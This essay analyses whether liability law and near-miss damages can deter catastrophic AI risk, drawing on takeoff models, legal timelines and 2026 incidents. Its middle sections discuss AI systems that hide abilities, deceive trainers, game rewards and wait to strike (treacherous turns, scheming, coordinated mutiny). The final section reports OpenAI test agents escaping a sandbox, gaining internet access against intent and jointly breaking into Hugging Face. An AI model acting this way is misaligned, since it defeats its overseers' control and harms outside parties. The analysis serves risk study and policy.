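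The 29% figure overstates how useful early harm is, because many of those runs would never have ended in decisive failure anyway. If people ignored every visible failure and kept building, decisive failure would eventually happen in about 21% of runs with all four generations and 20% with the jump. Visible harm would precede about 27% of those decisive failures with four generations but only 10% with the jump, so even in the gradual case nearly three-quarters would come without earlier visible harm.

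That proportion depends on how often weak systems fail visibly. If each of the first three generations had a 50% chance of a visible failure instead of 10%, harm would precede about 87% of decisive failures. Harm is therefore most likely to come first if flawed systems are widely used and their failures are hard to hide. These figures also depend on each generation's chance of failure being independent. If the same hidden trait made every generation behave well until the last, adding more generations would not make early harm more likely.

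In this model, a safe record should offer little reassurance. The first three generations pass without either kind of failure in 72% of runs, and the fourth still has a 20% chance of decisive failure.

In this calculation, three intermediate generations provide the same opportunities for harm whether they take three years or 30, if each has the same chance of failing. A shorter period might reduce that chance if fewer people used each generation before the next replaced it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" to describe how gradual a takeoff is, separately from its speed. In the model, a smooth takeoff produces more early harm than a sharp one because it has more intermediate generations that could fail.

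Calendar time becomes important once the harm has happened. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the question of whether a warning event comes before it is too late to respond effectively. In the gradual version of the model, about a third of visible failures happen in the third or fourth generation. By then, developers have at most one generation left to change, and they may already be training it.

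## Why the harm might not come first

The four-generation model assumes that intermediate systems will exist, that some of them will fail where outsiders can see it, and that those failures will have something in common with the one that matters most. Critics dispute all three assumptions. Some expect AI to skip the intermediate stage. Others accept that progress will be continuous but expect no early harm, because dangerous systems would hide, would all fail together or would never leave the laboratory. Weak systems might also hurt many people in ways that reveal little about strong ones.

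### A jump past the intermediate systems

Yudkowsky disputes that AI progress will be continuous, and his main evidence is the jump from apes to humans. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains could later do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which had helped anyone's ancestors to survive. Chimpanzees can't do even a small part of building a nuclear plant, because it takes so many unfamiliar skills at once. Yet the change from ape to human required relatively few added genes, which is why Yudkowsky thinks AI developers might stumble on a similar jump.

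Christiano's explanation, that evolution was not selecting for technological skill, limits how much anyone should learn from the apes. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, someone gave that explanation a 50% chance of being right. Then even if intelligence grows smoothly when people set out to improve it, the jump that actually happened had at least a 50% chance of occurring. Under the rival theory, that intelligence naturally comes in jumps, the chance was at most 100%. The evidence can therefore at most double the odds on the rival theory, which would raise a 10% probability to no more than about 18%.

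Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He thinks it shows only that AI might differ from evolution and gives no positive reason to expect AI's usefulness to rise smoothly.

He also argues that a small improvement can carry a system over a threshold, even without a jump in the technology. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to replace other methods of finding them, which the first AlphaFold could not do. Disasters can have thresholds too. Yudkowsky points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, did not have to follow a smaller attack in which one light aircraft killed 100. So even if the technology improves steadily, the harm could arrive all at once.

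For liability, the best reply is that AI needs far less capability to injure someone than to overpower everyone. A jump in capability prevents early harm only if it takes AI from below the first threshold to above the second, and by late 2026 AI was already between them. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and that other unreleased models had hacked an outside company. These systems are very capable, but they are not overwhelming. A jump could still happen from here, but it would no longer start from AI too weak to injure anyone.

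### A system that waits

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a world with many intermediate systems and early accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. It behaves better as they improve it, so they let it out, with fatal results.

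In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in the sandbox is no evidence against this, because friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well there in order to get out (Bostrom, quoted in Muehlhauser 2021, *Treacherous turns in the wild*).

The AI need not have planned the betrayal from the start. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Eventually it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

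The treacherous turn mainly challenges the step from continuity to harm, because the dangerous system hurts nobody until it is too late to sue. But Bostrom's story also casts doubt on whether the harm that does occur is relevant. The victims of the truck crash could sue, and their lawsuits would push the manufacturer to make its software smarter. Smarter software would prevent crashes, but it would not reduce the catastrophic risk and might even increase it. Under Weil's elasticity test, these victims would not be entitled to damages for a near miss.

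In a stranger variant, the AI expects that if its engineers shut it down, they will replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might then malfunction on purpose so that the engineers think they have learned something valuable and trust its successor more. Anyone injured in the malfunction could sue, but the court would probably draw the same wrong lesson as the engineers.

An AI's behavior can change suddenly even if its ability to hide what it does improves smoothly. Yudkowsky argues that before there is an AI that can hide everything it does from its programmers, there will be one that can hide only 95%, perhaps just two hours earlier. The earlier system won't misbehave, because it could get caught. A still weaker system might just learn to avoid whatever its operators flag as bad, and they would be delighted with it.

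One participant in the debate over Hubinger's essay separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If AI becomes good at deception and judgement before it can take over the world, the first takeover attempt will succeed, even if all three abilities grow gradually. The participant compared this to a mutiny. Sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew agree and know that the others agree, so the captain may get no warning from a smaller, failed mutiny.

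Weil, drawing on the work of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replies that waiting is risky for a misaligned system, which could push it to act too early. Weil told Filan that if the system cooperates for now, for instance by helping with safety research, further training may change its goals before it is strong enough to win.

A simple calculation shows when this would lead to a failed attempt. Suppose a system has a chance *q* of winning if it acts today, and a 90% chance if it waits and its goals survive. If the chance that its goals survive is *s* and it cares only about winning, it acts today when *q* is greater than 0.9*s*.

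| Chance of winning today | Acts today if its goals' chance of surviving is below | Chance that the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 81% | 90% | 19% |

Retraining therefore has to be a severe threat before a system will make an attempt that is likely to fail. A system with a 10% chance of winning today would wait unless it thought its goals had less than about a one-in-nine chance of surviving the wait. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that AI might reach great power through stalls and plateaus. Such slow progress makes the threat worse, because a system stuck on a plateau would have to survive more rounds of retraining. But a system that expected its successors to share its goals, as in Bostrom's variant, could wait through any number of rounds without risking those goals.

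Some misaligned systems would have no reason to wait. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes schemers as models whose goals extend beyond the "episode", the period whose results training directly pushes them to optimize. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes might learn the goal of getting the most coins in that time or the most coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Only a model with the long-term goal would gain from years of good behaviour. A model with the ten-minute goal would have to misbehave within those ten minutes or not at all, and people might catch it.

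If developers produce both short-sighted and patient systems, the short-sighted ones should cause some early harm. This weakens the claim that there will be no harm to sue over, but it doesn't fully restore the liability argument, because a developer could respond to the lawsuits by getting rid of the short-sighted systems and keeping the patient ones.

### Copies that fail together

Hubinger's reasons for expecting AI systems to be closely related are mostly economic. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train a rival. Those that do train their own will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each system to help build the next, which could inherit its flaws. Hubinger expects more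 reckless developers to enter the market eventually, but with systems too far behind by then to pose an existential risk.

In such a world, nearly all advanced systems would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. Misaligned systems could wait for the best moment and then act together, in a way people could not reverse. Hubinger thinks this could happen in a slow, continuous takeoff with many competing organisations. The objection is therefore to the claim that a continuous takeoff brings early harm, not to continuity itself.

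Homogeneity also weakens Weil's reply to the treacherous turn. A system has less reason to act early if its replacement will have similar goals, and there may be no honest AI to expose the dishonest ones. If a system were too clumsy to hide its deception, Hubinger expects that its developer would notice during training and not release it. Researchers could learn from that, but nobody would have a legal claim. Hubinger compares this to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory rather than having Chernobyl as an example.

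Hubinger's critic doubts that the systems would be so alike. Companies fine-tune a general model, training it further for particular jobs, and the critic thinks a system's alignment depends heavily on this stage. Hubinger answers that a sufficiently general system needs fine-tuning only to identify the task, so its underlying goals will stay the same. The critic also argues that similar systems wouldn't necessarily cooperate, since humans are built alike and still fight, and two identical systems that each seek power for themselves have conflicting aims.

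Even if the systems are alike, their similarity rules out early harm only if they also fail together suddenly. As a group, they would have to go from barely deceiving anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover, without an intermediate stage in which they tried and got caught. The critic thinks the usual arguments against sudden jumps apply to a group of systems as much as to a single one. The obvious objection is the mutiny comparison, since a crew can strike suddenly even though its strength has grown slowly. The critic's reply is therefore more convincing for careless systems than for patient ones, which could wait until they were strong enough.

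Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes takeovers by a single AI agent, by a group that coordinates, and by agents that seek power without coordinating but within the same period. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and another escapes in a different country six months later, people may have regained control of the first before they have to deal with the second, but they may not have if the escapes are only a few days apart. Agents that have no private way to communicate will find it harder to coordinate, at least until they are highly superintelligent. But a war, a natural disaster or the sight of one agent rebelling could lead many of them to act at once.

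When a shared flaw is an ordinary defect that involves no strategy, homogeneity should make early harm more likely. If a flaw occurs in one conversation in ten million, and copies of the model hold a billion conversations a day, it will occur about 100 times a day. Each victim's lawyers could also use evidence from the other victims' cases, because all the copies share the defect.

Simultaneous failure creates a different problem for liability, even when it falls far short of a takeover. If a fault did $1 million of harm to each of 100,000 people on the same day, the total would be $100 billion, ten times what current insurance policies cover. Courts could have handled the same harm in small amounts over time, but it would be non-compensable if it happened all at once.

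### What weak AI reveals about strong AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. AI may show no unambiguously alarming behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous.

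This objection to the step from continuity to harm assumes more harm than liability requires. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, and no developer could pay for their deaths. An insurance policy might cover 1,000 deaths, or about one eight-millionth of the population. An AI could do far less damage than its progress toward superintelligence might suggest and still cause more than enough harm for a liability case.

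Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they question whether early harm would be relevant, since they expect it to come only from much weaker systems. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers knew every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and explain how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

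AI developers can't investigate a failure in the same way, because they train their systems instead of designing them part by part. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

This would most weaken a legal claim based on a near miss. Under strict liability, victims could recover their own losses without explaining why the AI acted as it did. But if nobody knew what would have prevented the injury, they could hardly pass Weil's elasticity test and so collect damages for the larger risk.

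Carlsmith draws a more hopeful lesson from the Moon landing, which people got right on the first try. He argues that people generally manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. With AI, they can also learn from failures that fall short of extinction, including takeover attempts they catch.

The disagreement is therefore about how closely weak systems resemble strong ones, which probably depends on the flaw. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models become better at gaming those rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. If a weak model injured someone while gaming a test, the failure would have an obvious connection to what a stronger model might do, but an injury caused by a weak model's lack of knowledge would not. Weak systems would also not display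 any behaviour that appears only when a system is confident of winning.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad behaviour by AI systems, so that it will no longer be news when the systems try slightly harder to escape than they did last year. Courts should be less vulnerable to this than public opinion, because a long record of similar incidents makes the next injury more foreseeable, which would help the victim's case.

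### Models that stay inside the laboratory

For the report, which Axios published on 24 November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

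If laboratories used their strongest models only internally, gradual progress need not cause harm along the way. Each model might still be only somewhat more capable than the last, but the strongest would have no customers to injure. In an extreme version that Yudkowsky sketched in 2021, a laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, including some that build smaller AI systems. The laboratory then has the next generation work on improving itself. After a few rounds, one of the successors realises that it should hide its abilities and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Nobody outside the laboratory encounters any of these systems until the last one has escaped.

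If the third and fourth generations in the four-generation model stay inside, they can hurt outsiders only through a decisive failure. With all other probabilities unchanged, visible harm then comes first in about 19% of runs instead of 29%, and decisive failure comes first in about 17% instead of 15%. Visible harm is then only slightly more likely than decisive failure to come first, rather than almost twice as likely.

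Companies can also keep internal failures quiet. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). Most of the incidents were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Such incidents may be valuable evidence of what the models can do, but they don't give anyone an injury to sue over.

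Another obstacle is the limited scope of product liability. Weil told Filan that it applies only to commercial sellers, so it would not cover an AI system that a company built and used for its own purposes. Injured outsiders would have to rely on negligence or persuade a court to treat the company's work as abnormally dangerous.

The best reply is that a model can affect people outside a company even if the company hasn't released it. The unreleased models that Mills mentions hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI has also recently disclosed harm to outsiders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* mentions AI agents that leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website.

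Companies also have commercial reasons to release some of a model's work. Mills describes a possible compromise in which they keep the strongest models to themselves but give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A flawed answer from such a product could still injure someone. Internal use would therefore make early harm rarer, and probably harder to trace, but would not eliminate it.

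### What Weil concedes

Weil accepts that there might be too few near misses. "I don't know what the shape of the harm curve looks like," he told Filan, meaning how likely harms of different kinds are. Some ways for a system to fail might have no connection with near misses. Weil hopes that, because systems can vary in many respects, even if one system would never have a near miss, a very similar one would. A developer that couldn't tell which it had built would still have a reason to take care. This hope is weakest in the case Hubinger describes, where the similar systems share the same goals and the same patience.

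Weil (2024) states in *The limits of liability* that if a danger is too large to insure and unlikely to produce warning shots, near-miss damages will not reduce it, and developers will have too little incentive to prevent it.

The scheme's deterrent effect depends on whether the people running AI companies expect near misses. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that the scheme can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A developer convinced by Bostrom's argument, or convinced that its AI is harmless, would expect no lawsuits and have no financial reason to change its plans. Partly for this reason, Weil would add compulsory insurance, which was still part of the scheme when he presented it at Harvard in February 2026.

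Near misses may have to be very common compared with catastrophes, because there is a limit to what a court can collect. Let *p* be the probability that a system causes a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *n* the probability of a near miss and *L* the most that the developer can pay. To make the developer bear the full expected harm, *pH*, through near misses alone, each award must equal *pH/n*. The developer can pay that only if

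*n/p ≥ H/L*

If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm and the developer can pay at most $10 billion, near misses must be at least 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe for awards to cover the expected harm. If they were only eight times as likely, as in the illustration of Hanson's argument with 50% probabilities, the largest awards would cover 0.8% of the expected harm. Raising the limit to the $1 trillion that Weil assumed in the original paper would lower the required ratio to ten to one.

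## Whether courts and legislatures could act in time

The four-generation model has no dates. If the second generation injures someone, a lawsuit can make the fourth safer only if developers feel the threat of liability before they build it. That depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly the law responds. By late 2026, some well-informed people thought AI might escape human control in about the time a US lawsuit takes to reach trial.

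### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

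The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

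Employees using the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. The company's overall progress had only doubled, so if they were right, something other than individual productivity must be holding it back. But they may have overestimated, since some of these figures came from informal polls on Slack.

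Released models alone give a misleading idea of the pace of AI progress. The unreleased models rule out the view that a single model, Mythos, was an isolated jump and that progress had otherwise kept to its old rate. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this view could be defended on the public evidence alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A judge or legislator relying on public information that summer would probably have overestimated how much time was left.

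Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported at the end of November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for the faster progress of its models. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps develop later models, whereas "recursive self-improvement" often means AI that designs its successor without human help. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Google intends to keep humans overseeing the process because of concerns about losing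 control.

Some forecasters' timelines have become much shorter. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The same month Christiano, although he had argued for a slow takeoff, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

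On such short timelines, even a gradual takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test, because world output would have little time to double over four years before it doubled in one. Suppose AI improves smoothly and, three years from now, becomes powerful enough to start doubling output in a single year. For the takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling must be over by then, so it has to include the past year, when output grew by only about 2.8%. Output would then need to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. If only two years remained, it would need to grow by about 38% a year. Growth at either rate would require businesses to adopt the weaker systems extraordinarily quickly.

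Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for a slower timetable in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is a reason for caution about METR's estimate. If they are right, courts will have more time to respond to most kinds of harm. Slow adoption is less reassuring about takeover, because a system could escape from its developer before any customer had used it.

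### How long a lawsuit takes

In recent years, the median time from filing a civil case to trial in US federal court has been roughly three years, according to the judiciary's statistics. Only about one case in a hundred reaches trial, and the rest settle or end in some other way. A settlement can come much sooner and still cost the developer money, but its terms are often confidential and it sets no precedent. Other developers can be confident of what the law requires only after an appeals court has ruled, which usually takes most of another year, and a ruling in one state doesn't bind courts in other states.

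If AI progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, it would make 5.7 years of progress at the old rate in the three years between the filing of a case and its trial. METR's lowest estimate of the speedup gives 3.3 years and its highest gives 8.7. These figures assume no further acceleration, but METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent it. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Even at one new model every two months, the company would train 18 more before a case about the first came to trial.

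Lawsuits over large accidents can take far longer. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon settled with the federal and Alaskan governments in 1991 for at least $900 million. Fishermen, landowners and Alaska Natives brought their own claims, and in 1994 a jury awarded punitive damages to a group of more than 32,000 people. The parties then spent almost 14 years arguing over the amount.

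| Year | Decision | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Jury's verdict | $5 billion |
| 2002 | Trial judge, after an appeal | $4 billion |
| 2004 | Trial judge, on reconsideration | $4.5 billion |
| 2006 | Appeals court | $2.5 billion |
| 2008 | Supreme Court | $507.5 million |

The Supreme Court held that punitive damages in a maritime case like this should not exceed the compensatory damages, which left the plaintiffs with about a tenth of the jury's award. Interest dating back to 1996 later nearly doubled what Exxon had to pay.

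Few cases last 19 years, as the *Exxon Valdez* litigation did, but near-miss damages would give a developer similar reasons to keep litigating. The damages would be very large, far exceed the victims' own losses, and rest on a new legal theory. If a case over an AI accident in December 2026 followed the same timetable, the final ruling would come in March 2046.

### Liability by expectation

Weil proposes passing a statute before the first accident. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that courts can't credibly announce in advance how they will rule, because they decide cases only as they arise. In a hard takeoff, the early cases would not finish in time to make developers more cautious. A legislature could tell developers now that they will be strictly liable and will owe punitive damages for near misses.

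In the interview with Filan, Weil added that a case might never arise, because companies that expect to pay heavily for near misses may try hard enough to avoid them that nobody is hurt.

Filan thought ten cases would still be better than one, since some victims never sue and juries are unpredictable. Weil agreed more would help, but was not very worried about unpredictable juries as long as their awards roughly track the risk and are not biased in one direction. This is right if the developer can pay whatever is awarded. A company equally likely to owe $2 billion or $18 billion has the same expected cost as one certain to owe $10 billion. But if neither can pay more than $10 billion, the first company's expected payment is only $6 billion. Erratic awards therefore weaken deterrence when they are close to the limit of what a developer can pay, as near-miss awards often would be.

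A statute also deters only those who expect a court to enforce it against them while the money still matters. Suppose a developer's next system has a 1% chance of a near miss that would lead to $10 billion in damages, for an expected payment of $100 million. Suppose the developer also thinks that the award would have only a 50% chance of surviving appeal, and that each year there is a 25% chance of AI changing the world so much that an old judgment no longer matters, perhaps because AI has taken over or because the company has become too powerful to sue. If the case takes three years, the chance that the judgment still matters is 0.75³, or 42%, and the expected payment falls to about $21 million. If the case takes 19 years, the chance is 0.4% and the expected payment is about $210,000.

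The developers who expect the fastest takeoff are therefore the hardest to deter, even if they are the most worried about AI. Readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised similar objections. One doubted that liability would deter a company that could gain control of the future before a court resolved the case. Another suggested that any company able to kill millions of people with AI would become a geopolitical power and might care less about obeying national laws.

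Developers who think AI is harmless would ignore the statute too. Weil's example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who does not believe that AI threatens human survival. Under Weil's insurance requirement, a company whose leaders shared that view would have to convince a more cautious insurer that its system was safe.

Insurance could also influence a developer who expects a fast takeoff, because the premium is due before the system runs. In the example, an insurer that doubted the appeal but expected courts and money to go on mattering would value the risk at $50 million, more than twice the developer's figure. But if the insurer also believed that a judgment would soon be meaningless, it would have no reason to charge more than the developer thought the risk was worth. Lenders and shareholders who took a longer view than the company's leaders could have a similar effect by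 making it more expensive for a company exposed to large claims to raise money.

The statute should work best on a company that takes the danger seriously but still expects to answer to ordinary courts in ten years. Even then, it would work only if the company believed the law would last. A later legislature could repeal it, and Congress could override a state's version. Legislators would also have to pass it before any accident had alarmed their voters. As of early December 2026, none of the main bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law.

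### Whether disasters produce laws

Legislators might instead wait until a disaster creates a majority for legislation, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did. Congress had debated oil-spill liability for more than a decade without agreement, but within 17 months of the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final text in either chamber. The Act, passed four years before the jury reached its verdict, raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. But it gave owners 25 years, until 2015, to retire the last single-hulled tankers, and AI developers may not have that long to comply.

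Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people worried about AI should not count on anything similar. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and decides that the patients would cost less and suffer less if they were dead. Several thousand die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people don't believe the explanation, and others debate whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

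Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. AI safety researchers used to agree that an AI deceiving its trainers about its goals would be a reason to stop. When an AI did this in an experiment at Anthropic, experts argued over whether it was what they had feared, and the public got used to the idea that chatbots lie.

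One reader replied to Elmore that political scientists have reasonably good evidence that shocks create openings for new policy. The release of ChatGPT was such a shock and led to a burst of policymaking, although little of it lasted. The reader agreed with Elmore that campaigners must lay the groundwork beforehand. The Oil Pollution Act supports both points, since the spill created the majority needed to pass it, but Congress could already draw on years of work on oil-spill bills.

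The hospital case would go better in court than in politics. Because the victims died, their families have a recognised claim, and a single family can sue without persuading the rest of the country that AI is dangerous. Elmore expects lawyers to offer whatever explanation protects their clients, but a hospital facing a lawsuit would have a strong reason to show that the AI was at fault. Its lawyers could demand the developer's records and question the developer's engineers under oath. Confusion could still defeat the claim if it lasted past the deadline for suing. Many states give families only about two years to sue over a death, although some allow longer if the cause was hidden.

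Finding one plaintiff for a lawsuit is much easier than finding a majority to pass a statute, but the plaintiff has to prove what happened and must have suffered a loss that the law recognises. Some of the disasters that people most often expect to change public opinion about AI would be difficult to use as the basis for either a lawsuit or a statute.

| Event | Obstacle to a new law | Obstacle to a lawsuit |
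|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | AI's role is hard to establish, and AI may seem to be the best defence | The same lack of proof, and losses too large to collect |
| AI that gives one army a sudden advantage | Rival governments want the technology too | US law largely bars claims over combat |
| AI-assisted attack on power, fuel or water supplies | Legislators may want more AI for defence | Many victims lose only time or money |

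Pandemics are hard to trace even when nobody suspects AI. Scientists still dispute the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Showing that an AI model had helped design a virus would be harder, especially if the culprits divided the work among several models and accounts.

Attacks on infrastructure should be easier to trace to AI, but the public response may depend on how much they disrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security industry. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and the White House got involved after drivers had to queue for petrol. If such attacks gradually became more common, people might get used to them before one was bad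 enough to lead to a law.

COVID-19 is the most discouraging precedent. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts were already worried about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or infectious to study them. Nobody knows whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that even a remote chance that one did should have justified banning the riskiest experiments, since few scientists perform them and the benefits so far have been negligible. As of August 2025, this research was still largely unrestricted worldwide. The US government seemed inclined to stop funding it, but the subject had become more politicised, which may have made a ban harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

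Plaintiffs could not have made up for that failure. A court would have had to find that a leak was more likely than not, whereas a legislature can ban an activity because of a 10% chance that it killed millions of people. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for legislation when a disaster's cause is uncertain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a shock that led to far more action than it justified. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to restrict AI might use a minor accident in the same way. Supporters of liability would need to have a bill ready, though not necessarily in Congress. Tort law is mostly state law, so passing a bill in one large state could be enough to worry any developer whose systems might injure people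 there. Courts would probably still judge the accident that prompted the law under the old rules, because punishing a company retroactively raises constitutional problems. The new law would influence only systems that developers had not yet built or released.

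## What AI accidents up to 2026 show

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several outside organisations without being told to. The best-documented case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-ins are the most direct evidence so far on whether compensable harm comes before decisive failure. They injured nobody, and the known losses were modest. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment meant to be closed, and hundreds of them had worked together to take over other people's computers.

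### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, or "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. The company ran the test without many of the safeguards in its customer products, and without the software it uses elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning.

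The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the store to gain internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it in July, the managers who handled the outage did not realise that agents were using it to communicate. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed.

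On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had intended each of them to work alone. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly took part.

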